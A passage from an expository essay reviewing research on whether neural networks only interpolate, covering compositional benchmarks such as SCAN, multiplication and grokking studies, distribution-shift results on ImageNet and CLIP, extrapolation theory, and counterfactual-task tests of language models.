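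The method also worked on SCAN. The researchers shuffled the meanings of words from one episode to the next, so the network practised working out meanings from a few examples. The network reached 99.8% accuracy on the "jump" split, compared with 0.7% for a transformer of the same design with ordinary training.

| Withheld from training in SCAN | Recurrent networks, best design (2017) | Codex with least-to-most prompts (2022) | Transformer trained on episodes (2023) |
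|---|---|---|---|
| A random selection of commands | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.98% |
| Commands of more than 22 actions | 20.8% | 99.7% | 0% |
| Longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The result in the "jump" row refutes the claim that a standard network cannot combine a new word with known ones. But as the row above it shows, the same method failed every test in the length split and three kinds of new sentence structure in another benchmark, COGS. Lake and Baroni conclude that their network succeeds when the new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the phrases within it are new. In the distributional sense, this is still interpolation, but between whole tasks instead of between commands.

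A critic who accepts this has changed the claim, but the new version can still be shown false. It predicts that networks will fail on kinds of episode that training did not include, and the length split fits this prediction. There is also some evidence against it. In the invented language, the network handled 77.8% of phrases whose outputs were longer than any in the examples. This does not clearly refute the new claim, because training episodes for that language may have included similar jumps in length.

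### Multiplication

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied long multiplication, which combines one-digit products, sums and carries. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, covering sizes such as 3 digits by 3 and 4 digits by 2. The model was nearly perfect on new problems of those sizes, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Writing out the working, both in training and in the answers, did not help with larger problems, and neither did running 420,000 training steps at a cost of $50,000.

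This fits the prediction, but a rival explanation fits as well. Suppose that a network makes a mistake with probability ε at each of *n* steps, independently, and never recovers. It then gets the whole problem right with probability

(1 − ε)^*n*.

If ε is 1%, the chance of getting every step right is about 90% for ten steps and 37% for a hundred. Dziri and colleagues prove a more careful version that also allows for right answers reached by luck. The formula has no term for the training data, so accuracy would fall on longer problems even if the network had practised every step equally often.

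To tell the explanations apart, Dziri and colleagues counted how often each part of a calculation, together with everything leading up to it, had occurred in training. The partial calculations in problems the model got right had occurred much more often. The researchers conclude that the model matches parts of calculations it has seen instead of carrying out the method. But this is only a correlation, and it could arise because calculations with many zeros or small digits may be both more common and easier.

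Two other findings support this. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers (37 × 48 ends in 6 because 7 × 8 does), and models often got the last digit right in otherwise wrong answers. On 4-digit by 2-digit problems of a kind not in training, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one error in the written steps, so those answers can't have come from the steps alone. Dziri and colleagues suggest that many such products were in the pretraining data. If so, contamination made the model look better at composing than it is.

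### When the same novelty gives opposite results

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts. One task was to combine two facts into a third. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" together imply that Barack's wife was born in 1964. The network had to answer directly, without writing down intermediate steps.

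The dataset had 2,000 invented entities with 20 facts each. The network saw 5% of these 40,000 facts only on their own, never as part of a joined fact. It saw the other 95% on their own too, along with many of the joined facts built from them. By about 14,000 training steps, it had fitted the training set almost perfectly, but its accuracy on new joined facts built from the 95% had never exceeded 9.2%. After roughly fifty times as many steps, it got nearly all of them right, a late jump in generalisation that researchers call "grokking". Its accuracy on joined facts built from the 5% was still zero after 2 million steps.

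The other task was to compare two entities, for example by age. Again, the network saw some facts (this time 10%) only on their own, not in comparisons. After long training, it could use those facts in comparisons too.

In both tasks, every part of a test item had occurred in training, but the combination had not. The results differ because the network handles the two tasks differently. Wang and colleagues traced which internal values changed the answer and found that in the first task, the lower layers look up the first fact and the upper layers look up the second. The network therefore needs a second copy of the facts in its upper layers, but training does not lead it to store a fact there if that fact never appears in second place. To compare two ages, the network looks up both at the same time in the lower layers, which hold all the facts.

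If this explanation is right, layers that share their weights should need only one copy of the facts. Wang and colleagues report that a version of weight sharing improved results on the 5%. Similarly, a convolutional network copied the odd numbers because it applied the same weight to every digit.

Wang and colleagues also built a harder comparison task, in which the network had to find two linking entities among thousands of facts. Their small transformer got 99.3% right. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two of the leading chatbot models of the time, were given the facts as text and got between 11.3% and 37.3% right, where guessing gives 33.3%. The small transformer had been trained on those facts, so its higher score is not evidence that it composes better in general.

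### Reasoning models and harder mathematics

In 2025, researchers moved the question to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, wrote 40 programs that generate mathematics problems at about the level of a hard school competition. This gave them control over the problems used for further training. They separate three ways in which a test problem can go beyond that training:

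- It can be a larger problem of a known type, such as counting rectangles in a 12-sided figure after training on 8-sided ones.
- It can need two skills that training taught separately. After practice with common factors of whole numbers and with solving polynomials, the test might ask for the greatest common divisor of *x*⁵ + *x*³ − *x*² − 1 and *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4. They factor into (*x*² + 1)(*x*³ − 1) and (*x*² + 1)(*x*² − 4), so the answer is *x*² + 1.
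- It can need a new approach. How many words of length *n* can one spell with *n* − 1 copies each of *a*, *b* and *c*? Listing cases is slow. It is easier to count all 3^*n* words and subtract the three that use a single letter *n* times.

Qwen models, a family of open models from Alibaba, did clearly better on larger problems of known types after training on the separate skills. The training helped little with problems that combined those skills and hardly at all with problems that need a new approach. These results roughly match the prediction. The models' pretraining data presumably included plenty of mathematics, including polynomial factors, which ought to have made the combined problems easier.

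The test of existing leading models, including DeepSeek-R1, is harder to interpret because the faults that Sun and colleagues found have little to do with whether a problem is new. Accuracy fell to almost zero as problems grew more complex. Models often reached the right answer early, then spent most of their output checking it or abandoned it. On the largest problems, they often failed by skipping tedious calculations rather than by making arithmetic mistakes.

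A similar doubt applies to *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved small versions but failed completely beyond a certain size, even with the method written out in the prompt. Many readers took this as proof that the models don't reason.

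Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that some of the failures came from flaws in the test. The shortest solution for *n* discs has 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767 moves, too many to list within the models' output limits. He reports that models could write a correct short program for 15 discs instead. Another puzzle asked for pairs of people to cross a river under certain rules, in a boat with three seats. The Apple researchers had marked the models wrong for not solving it with six or more pairs, which is impossible.

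The point about the river puzzle is decisive, but output limits don't explain all of the Hanoi failures. Models already failed at around ten discs, where the 1,023-move solution fits within the limits. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had models solve the Hanoi puzzle a few moves at a time, and they still had trouble at about eight discs. On solvable river puzzles, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs.

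Dziri and colleagues' formula offers a simple explanation for the Hanoi results. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would complete 8 discs (255 moves) about 77% of the time, 10 discs about 36% of the time, and 15 discs almost never. Each added disc doubles the number of moves, so a small, constant error rate can make the success rate seem to collapse suddenly. The puzzle and its solution are standard in programming courses, so they were certainly in the models' training data. Failing to carry out a long, familiar procedure is a real weakness, but it is poor evidence that networks fail on new combinations.

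### Does scale solve it?

Wang and colleagues found that enlarging the network, or adding more facts with the same proportion of joined facts, did not help the network join facts it had seen only on their own. But in *Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization* (2025), Redhardt, Akram and Schug found that standard networks learn to handle new combinations of task parts as the network and dataset grow, provided the training data cover the space of tasks well enough. The two results are compatible because more data helps if it shows the parts in more of the positions where the test will need them, and Wang and colleagues' extra facts did not do this.

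It is less clear that long training produces an ability that carries over to new material. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) follows up Wang and colleagues' work using transformers that share weights between layers. For questions built from familiar facts, networks follow the same internal path before and after grokking, and long training mainly fits memorised facts into that path. Grokking and the path can each occur without the other. Even a network that has grokked and formed the path may do worse than expected when combining new facts.

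## Does performance fall as test data move away from the training data?

Performance usually falls as test data move away from the training data, but it is hard to show that unfamiliarity causes the fall, because unfamiliar inputs are often harder too. Compositional tests only recombine familiar parts, but networks in use also receive inputs that are unfamiliar as a whole, such as tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. Marcus's distributional version of the claim predicts that networks will do badly on such inputs.

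### Rare inputs and inputs outside the support

Test data can contain the same kinds of input as the training data in different proportions, or they can contain kinds that never occurred in training. Changed proportions are enough to lower accuracy. If inputs of kind *k* make up a share *q*_k of the test data, and the network gets a fraction *a*_k of them right, its accuracy is

*q*₁*a*₁ + *q*₂*a*₂ + …

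Suppose a network reads 99% of road signs correctly by day and 80% at night, and night scenes make up 10% of its training photographs. On test photographs with the same mix, its accuracy is 97.1%. If half the photographs in December show night scenes, its accuracy drops to 89.5%, although the network hasn't changed and every input is of a kind that occurred in training. If the training photographs contain no snow, a snow-covered sign is outside the support, and the accuracy *a*_k on such signs can't be estimated from the training data.

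*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines extrapolation as prediction outside the support of the training distribution, meaning the set of inputs that distribution can produce. For example, a network trained on numbers between −1 and 1 extrapolates when it makes a prediction at 3. This definition doesn't work for photographs, because random noise in a camera's sensor gives every possible grid of pixels some tiny probability, so strictly speaking no image is outside the support. The claim that networks fail only outside the support is therefore vacuous for photographs.

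Researchers therefore work with looser categories called domains, such as photographs and drawings. These are hard to keep apart when the training data come from the web. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues trained a classifier to separate natural images from "renditions" such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They applied it to LAION-200M, which contains about 200 million captioned images from the web. At least 7.9% of these, or about 16 million, were renditions. Depending on how certain the classifier had to be, between 25% and 64% of the images were neither clearly natural nor clearly renditions. Even ImageNet, whose annotators were told to avoid drawings and paintings, contained at least 0.4% renditions, or about 5,000 images. A test set of sketches that differed from earlier networks' training data may therefore resemble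 many images in LAION.

### A second test set for ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to make the shift as small as possible. They collected 10,000 new photographs by repeating the steps that produced ImageNet's test images. They searched the photo site Flickr for pictures from about the same years and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to select those that showed the right object. Typical models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new photographs, and the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

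Chance can't explain the drop in accuracy, because with 10,000 images it accounts for only about one percentage point either way. Years of tuning models to the old test set could also have caused the drop, but then the newest models would have lost the most, and they lost slightly less than the older ones. The remaining explanation is some difference between the old photographs and the new.

The researchers looked for it in the workers' choices. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it for its category is its selection frequency. From the same pool of candidates, Recht and colleagues built three test sets with different selection frequencies:

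| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for every image | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same website, but accuracy varies by 14 points among them. The models do better on pictures that people readily recognise as examples of the category. This looks like an effect of difficulty rather than distance from the training data.

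The original test images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so the first set should have been about as easy. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explain why it was harder. A selection frequency based on about ten workers is a noisy estimate. If an image scores 7 out of 10, its true frequency could be 0.6 or 0.8, and 0.6 is more likely if the image comes from a pool with many poor candidates. The new images came from an unfiltered pool, so their true frequencies were on average lower than their scores. After Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again and corrected for this bias, only about 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

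Recht and colleagues also describe a simple model in which only difficulty matters. Each classifier has a skill *s*, and the images in a test set have difficulties with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The classifier's accuracy is then

Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ is, as before, the cumulative bell curve. If the new images are harder by the same average amount for every classifier, and equally varied, the quantity in the brackets falls by the same amount for all of them. A fall of 0.34 fits well. It turns original accuracies of 82.9%, 78.3%, 56.5% and 35.1% into 72.9%, 67.1%, 43.0% and 23.5%. The measured accuracies were 72.2%, 67.0%, 44.0% and 24.1%. The last of the four classifiers isn't a deep network at all, but an older method. Nothing in the formula refers to the training data.

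Recht and colleagues warn against taking this as the true explanation. In their companion experiment on CIFAR-10, models lost between 3 and 15 points, but people did about as well on the new images that were hardest for the models as on the corresponding original ones. The new images may therefore be harder for these models but not for people, and that could still be because such images are rare in the training data.

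### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, asked how far the pattern extends. Earlier theory gave only a limit. If *D* is the training distribution and *D*′ the test distribution, then for any classifier

|accuracy on *D* − accuracy on *D*′| ≤ *d*(*D*, *D*′).

One choice for *d* is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. If the distributions have no inputs in common, *d* is 1, and the limit allows any accuracy from 0 to 100%. The limit also allows two classifiers that are equally accurate on familiar data to differ greatly in accuracy on shifted data.

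In practice, models with similar accuracy on familiar data often have similar accuracy on shifted data. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. They first transformed both accuracies with the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, Φ, as the difficulty model suggests. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a line. In one test, 162 models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 were tested on images from 2016 to 2018, and the line explained 98.4% of the variation (R²). Larger training sets, longer training and different designs moved models along the same line.

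The CIFAR-10 models included nearest-neighbour classifiers, which fell on the same line as deep networks. At a given accuracy on familiar images, the networks lost about as much under the shift as these methods, which plainly rely on stored examples. This is a problem for the view that deep networks cope better with new data because they learn something different in kind. It doesn't prove that networks work the same way as nearest-neighbour classifiers, since the difficulty model predicts the same line for any kind of classifier.

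Accuracy on familiar data does not always predict accuracy on shifted data. For breast-tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data, models with 95% accuracy on familiar slides scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95%. In photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, the line relating the two accuracies was different for networks pretrained on ImageNet than for networks trained from scratch. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with many irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that the models that do best on familiar data do worst on shifted data.

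The line helps researchers predict how much accuracy a model will lose, but they have to find a separate line for each shift by testing models on the shifted data. They cannot calculate it from the distance between the datasets alone.

### Sketches and CLIP

Researchers can separate the effect of distance from that of difficulty by keeping the test images fixed and changing the training data. The test is then equally difficult for every network, so any difference in accuracy must come from training. Two studies from largely the same group in Tübingen did this with CLIP, OpenAI's network for matching images with captions. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the one that fits best. Versions of CLIP trained on hundreds of millions of web images do far better than earlier networks on test sets of sketches and paintings, which people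 took as evidence that CLIP could go beyond its training data.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) suspected that CLIP generalized well because its training data contained images similar to the test images. They measured the similarity of two images by comparing the numbers that a trained CLIP network computes for them. LAION-400M, a web collection of 400 million images, contained near copies of 3.1% of the images in a test set called ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's own training set contained near copies of 0.04%. CLIP's accuracy on the sketches rose with similarity, from about 35% when the most similar training image was rather different to as much as 69% when there was a duplicate. Bonnasse-Gahot had found much the same relation between distance and errors in small networks.

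The group then retrained CLIP on data that were no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is. For each sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. CLIP's accuracy fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. If closeness explained CLIP's success, accuracy should have fallen to about 14%, as the line for ImageNet-trained networks predicts.

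However, sketches of other things remained. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this in 2023 and said that CLIP might combine the two. They did not try to remove all sketches because it was unclear whether, for example, a tattoo or a small drawing on an object in a photograph should count as one.

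In 2024 the group drew the boundary by hand. They labelled 19,000 web images and 12,000 test images, counting images with fine natural texture as natural and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. With the resulting classifier, they found that at least 6.4% of the data left after the 2023 deletions were still renditions. They then extracted 57 million images that were almost certainly natural and trained CLIP on those alone. They also cleaned the test sets, some of which contained images from the wrong domain. Accuracy is an average over five natural test sets and seven rendition test sets:

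| Training data, 57 million images each | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The networks are the same size, were trained on the same number of images, and do about equally well on natural images, but the one trained without renditions gets fewer than half as many renditions right. The test images are the same in every row, so their difficulty cannot explain the gap. The gap hardly changed as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images, which is some evidence that more photographs alone would not close it.

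Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude in the 2024 paper that training on web data creates only the "illusion" of generalisation to new domains. That seems a little too strong. A score of 17.8% is far better than guessing among hundreds of categories. The group also found that networks trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so networks learn something about drawings from photographs.

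The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible, although the 2024 paper presents its result as a direct challenge to the earlier one. Deleting the training images closest to the test images reduced performance only slightly, while deleting the whole domain reduced it a lot. Performance therefore depends more on whether the training data include a test image's domain than on whether they include a near match for it. This counts against Chollet's requirement that a new input be very close to something in the training data, at least if CLIP's own measure of closeness is a fair one. It supports Marcus's distributional version, provided that someone defines the domains. The Tübingen group defined them in a labelling handbook before the test, so the prediction could have failed.

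### What networks do far from the data

The claim that networks fail far from their data says little about what the failure looks like, and theory can say more. For networks built from ReLUs, Xu and colleagues proved that predictions become a straight line as the input moves away from zero in a fixed direction. If **v** is the direction and *t* the distance, then for large *t*

*f*((*t* + *h*)**v**) − *f*(*t***v**) ≈ β*h*,

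where the slope β depends on the training data and the direction but not on *t*.

A ReLU passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise gives zero. Far enough along any direction, every unit stays in one of these two states, so the network only multiplies and adds fixed numbers, and its output follows a straight line. Xu and colleagues showed that the slope approaches its final value at a rate proportional to 1/*t*, where *t* is the distance from the origin. Their proof covers very wide networks with one hidden layer trained in very small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks, the output became linear almost as soon as the inputs left the training range.

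Suppose such a network learns *x*² from examples between −1 and 1 and continues with the curve's slope at the edge, which is 2. At *x* = 3 it predicts 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, while the right answer is 9. By the same reasoning, it should fail to extrapolate most curved functions but succeed on linear ones. In the experiments, ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots. They extrapolated linear functions, but only if the training data covered every direction from the origin. When one coordinate was constant throughout training, they failed even on linear functions. Marcus's even numbers have such a coordinate, because their last binary digit is always 0.

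Xu and colleagues also showed how to build the nonlinear part of a problem into a network's design, so that the network doesn't have to learn it. To find the shortest route to a town, one can take each neighbouring town, add its own shortest distance to the length of the road from there, and pick the smallest total. A network that learns the whole procedure must learn this last step, which isn't linear. If the design already picks the smallest total, the network only has to learn addition, and it can handle maps larger than any in its training. As with the convolutional network that copied odd numbers, the success depends on what people built into the network.

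Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern for images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to move towards the best answer a model could give without using the input. For a classifier whose ten categories are equally common, that answer is a probability of 10% for each. This held across eight datasets and several network designs.

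In Kang and colleagues' explanation, each layer adds a set of constants to the product of its weights and the incoming signal. During training, the signals come to lie mostly in the few directions to which the weights respond. An unfamiliar image produces a signal that lies partly in other directions, so less of it gets through. After several layers little is left except the constants, which come close to the best single answer to give for every input. Kang and colleagues measured the shrinking signal in small networks trained on digits and photographs, and they also checked that the constants alone give roughly that answer.

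The linear growth found by Xu and colleagues and the constant predictions found by Kang and colleagues can both hold because they concern different kinds of distance from the training data. Xu and colleagues let input values grow without limit. A rotated digit or a noisy photograph is unfamiliar, but its pixel values are not unusually large, and the theory in Kang and colleagues' paper assumes inputs of limited size.

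Both results conflict with the idea that networks answer arbitrarily outside their data. Reverting to a fixed response can even be useful. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each choice: 1 for naming the right category, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common categories, the average reward for a blind guess is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so the best fixed response is to decline. The networks tended to decline on unfamiliar images.

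However, the researchers found exceptions, including adversarial inputs. They measured unfamiliarity by how easily a simple classifier could tell the test set from the training set. Like compound divergence, this measure describes a whole test set, not a single image, and it doesn't separate distance from difficulty. Heavy noise makes an image both less familiar and harder to recognize, and a good classifier should be less certain about a noisy image even if such images are familiar.

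*Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) proves that extrapolation succeeds under certain conditions. It considers functions of many variables that are holomorphic, meaning so smooth that their values in one region determine their values elsewhere. The training inputs have every coordinate between −1 and 1. The test inputs may come from any distribution on a larger box, where coordinate *i* lies between −ω_i and ω_i, so they can all be outside the training range.

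Two quantities describe the function: a number *b*_i for each variable, which is small if the function is very smooth in that variable, and an overall allowance ε. If all the ω_i equal one number ω, the main condition is

(*ζ*^(2/*p* − 1) − 1) × (*b*₁ + *b*₂ + …) < ε, with *ζ* = ω + √(ω² − 1).

With *m* training examples, the error is roughly proportional to *m*^(1 − 1/*p*), ignoring logarithms and noise, where *p* is between 0 and 1. For a box 25% larger in every direction, ω is 1.25 and *ζ* is 1.25 + 0.75 = 2. Choosing *p* = 1/2 makes the first factor 2³ − 1 = 7. So if the *b*_i add up to less than ε/7 and shrink fast enough, doubling the number of examples roughly halves the error, even outside the training range. A larger box or a faster rate requires a smoother function.

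The earlier limit includes the distance between the distributions however much data there is, but in this guarantee only the size of the box matters. The result holds for the best fit within a family of networks built to imitate polynomials, so it doesn't show that gradient descent on an ordinary network would find the same solution. Like any such proof, it also has to assume something about the unseen region, because functions that agree on the training range can differ outside it, as the earlier sine and polynomial do outside −π to π. The proof still refutes the general claim that no network can be reliable outside the support of its data. Whether a network can be depends on the function as well as the distance.

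### Marcus's conjecture about GPT-3

In 2021 Marcus conjectured that GPT-3 makes its errors on items far from its training data. He added that nobody could test this without access to the data, which OpenAI had not published. Researchers have since worked around this problem in three ways: they use models whose data are public, compare tasks that differ only in how common they are, or trace answers back to training documents.

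In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues studied GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights that EleutherAI trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, and asked GPT-J to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50 after showing it two worked examples in the prompt. The model got 35.9% right overall, but its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most common tenth than when it was among the least common tenth. It was over 20 points more accurate on problems that began with 24 than on those that began with 23, a less common number. For addition, where the model got 88.2% right overall, the gap between the most and least common tenths was 16.8 points.

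These figures fit Marcus's conjecture if "far" means "rare". But even the rare numbers occurred millions of times, so this is an effect of frequency well inside the support of the training data. Common numbers such as 2, 10 and 20 may also be easier to multiply by, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap that explains. Converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, showed almost no gap. This suggests that frequency matters less when the rule is simple, or that the model had learned this particular rule. A good control would be a model trained on a corpus in which every number is equally common.

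McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, controlled for difficulty by comparing tasks that are equally hard. Because language models learn by predicting the next word of internet text, they predicted that the models would do better on common tasks and likely answers, even where probability should be irrelevant. In a shift cipher, for example, each letter moves a fixed number of places through the alphabet. Undoing a shift of 13 takes the same work as undoing a shift of 12, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online, where people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. GPT-4 did well on the shift of 13 and poorly on the shift of 12. It also gave the correct answer when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the rule for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

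The probability of the answer had an effect too, with the task held fixed:

| Task for GPT-4 | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |

This is stronger evidence than the number counts, because the rule is the same in both columns. The mistakes also suggest the cause. When GPT-4 failed to decode "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of 12, it produced a fluent sentence about not being prepared for the apocalypse. A model that only partly works out the letters can fill the gaps with whatever text is most likely. If one candidate sentence is a thousand times more common than another, the model will choose the rarer one only when the evidence from the letters favours it by more than a thousand to one. If the model works out the letters exactly, only one sentence fits, so its probability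 doesn't matter.

GPT-4's training data are secret, so McCoy and colleagues had to estimate how common a task was from other internet text. People also remember sentences better than jumbled words, so a preference for likely text isn't unique to networks. And GPT-4 correctly reversed 53% of the improbable lists, though few of those exact lists can have been in its training data. The effect is a matter of degree, so it doesn't show the boundary that "merely interpolates" suggests.

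Reasoning models narrow the gap but don't close it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (October 2024), the same five researchers repeated the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. They reported large improvements, especially on rare variants of common tasks, but o1 was still more accurate on likely examples and used fewer words of reasoning on them. If the cause is incomplete decoding, writing out each step should help in this way, because it leaves the model less to fill in.

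Counting words can't show which parts of the training data a model uses. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) estimated how much each document in a sample of 2.5 billion words and word fragments contributed to a model's answers. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and they were mostly different for each question. For simple mathematics problems, the influential documents rarely contained the answer. The same documents tended to influence many problems of one type, and they often showed how to solve that type with a formula or code.

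So the models depended on having seen the method and were not just looking up nearby answers, although the sample was a small part of the training data and an answer could have been in the rest. The finding resembles the CLIP result, in which examples of the right kind mattered more than close copies of the test items. It also affects how one should measure distance, because a sum with new numbers may be far from every sum in the training data but close to many worked examples of the method.

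Marcus's original obstacle no longer applies to some models. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo language models, and its tool OLMoTrace (2025) finds passages in those data that match a model's output word for word. An exact match can reveal copying, but the lack of one doesn't show that a question was far from the data, since the same method may appear there in other words. A better test would borrow the design of the CLIP study. One could train two small language models, one on a public corpus and the other on a copy in which other text replaces every text about shift ciphers, then give both the same ciphers to decode. The questions would be equally hard for both models, so a difference in their scores would measure how much the removed texts contributed.

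## Do models fail when the rules of a familiar task are changed?

Language models from 2023 often failed when researchers changed one rule of a familiar task. The best models from 2025 and 2026 lose much less performance, at least in planning, where researchers have repeated the test on successive generations of models.

McCoy and colleagues compared a common cipher with a rare one that takes the same work to decode. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, made the same kind of comparison for eleven tasks that models do well. For each task, they created a "counterfactual" version that changes one assumption shared by most training examples but requires the same reasoning. A model that has learned a general method should do about equally well on both versions, while one whose method works only under the usual assumption should do worse on the counterfactual version.

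### One addition in two bases

In base 10, the 4 in 47 means four tens. In base 9 it means four nines, so 47 in base 9 is the number we usually write as 43.

When you add 47 and 35, the last column is 7 + 5, which makes twelve. In base 10, twelve is one ten and 2 left over, so you write 2 and carry 1. In base 9, it is one nine and 3 left over, so you write 3 and carry 1. The next column is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 in both bases, so the answer is 82 in base 10 and 83 in base 9.

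The method is the same each time. If a column has digits *a* and *b*, the carry from the previous column is *c* and the base is *B*, then

written digit = remainder of (*a* + *b* + *c*) ÷ *B*, and carry 1 if *a* + *b* + *c* ≥ *B*.

Only *B* changes, so a model that has learned this rule needs to replace one number, while a model that has learned that "7 + 5 ends in 2" will answer 82. Sums without a carry, such as 23 + 14, have the same answer in both bases, so they can't be used to distinguish the two models.

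Wu and colleagues used rules that are less common than the familiar ones but may still appear in the training data. Many textbooks explain base 9, for example, but it is much rarer than base 10. Their method therefore tests the distributional sense of interpolation, in which a rule can be more or less new.

A model could also fail because it misread the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, an easier question whose answer differs between the usual rule and the changed one. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one. The number after 28 is 30, because base 9 has no digit 9.

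### Eleven tasks with a changed rule

The table gives GPT-4's scores. Wu and colleagues told it to think step by step, except when it wrote programs.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Work out what a Python program prints | Lists start at position 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
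| Write a Python program | The same | 82.5% | 40.5% | 78.1% |
| Find a sentence's main subject and verb | Five other word orders (average) | 76.0% | 68.6% | 97.0% |
| Decide whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Give the coordinates of objects | Compass directions swapped or rotated | 98.0% | 9% to 71% | 100% |
| Draw an object by writing code | Upside down | 86.0% | 51.0% | 99.0% |
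| Place the fingers for a guitar chord | Some strings retuned | 42.5% | 10.0% to 25.8% | 100% |
| Name a particular note of a melody | A different key | 64.3% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| Decide whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Complete a set in the card game SET | The rule for one attribute reversed | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-4 did worse under every changed rule, usually by a wide margin, although it passed most of the comprehension checks. GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, the other models in the study, mostly did worse too. Some of their failures are harder to interpret because the model may not have understood the new rule. Without writing out its steps, Claude got 99.8% of the sums right in base 10 and 0.2% in base 9, but it passed only 47.5% of the comprehension checks for base 9.

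A changed rule can also be harder than the familiar one. Wu and colleagues admit that base 11 needs an extra digit and that sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. But GPT-4 got 74.0% right in base 16, which needs six extra digits, and only 38.6% in base 9. It also did better in base 8 (60.2%) than in base 9, even though base 9 is closer to base 10. Programmers use bases 8 and 16 often and base 9 hardly ever, so frequency explains the order of these scores better than difficulty does.

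A changed rule can also add steps if the model goes through the familiar version. To add 47 and 35 in base 9, it might convert them to 43 and 32 in base 10, add those to get 75, and convert that back to 83. The three conversions add three chances for error. Wu and colleagues reply that a model that needs this detour shows that it depends on the usual rule. That is reasonable, but the model must also apply the new rule correctly to make the detour, and musicians often move a melody to another key in the same way.

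With 16 worked sums in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 88.4% in base 9 and to 99.9% in base 8, which matched its accuracy in base 10. Sixteen examples can't contain the answers to 1,000 test sums, so GPT-4 had a method that it could adapt to another base but did not use reliably without examples. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

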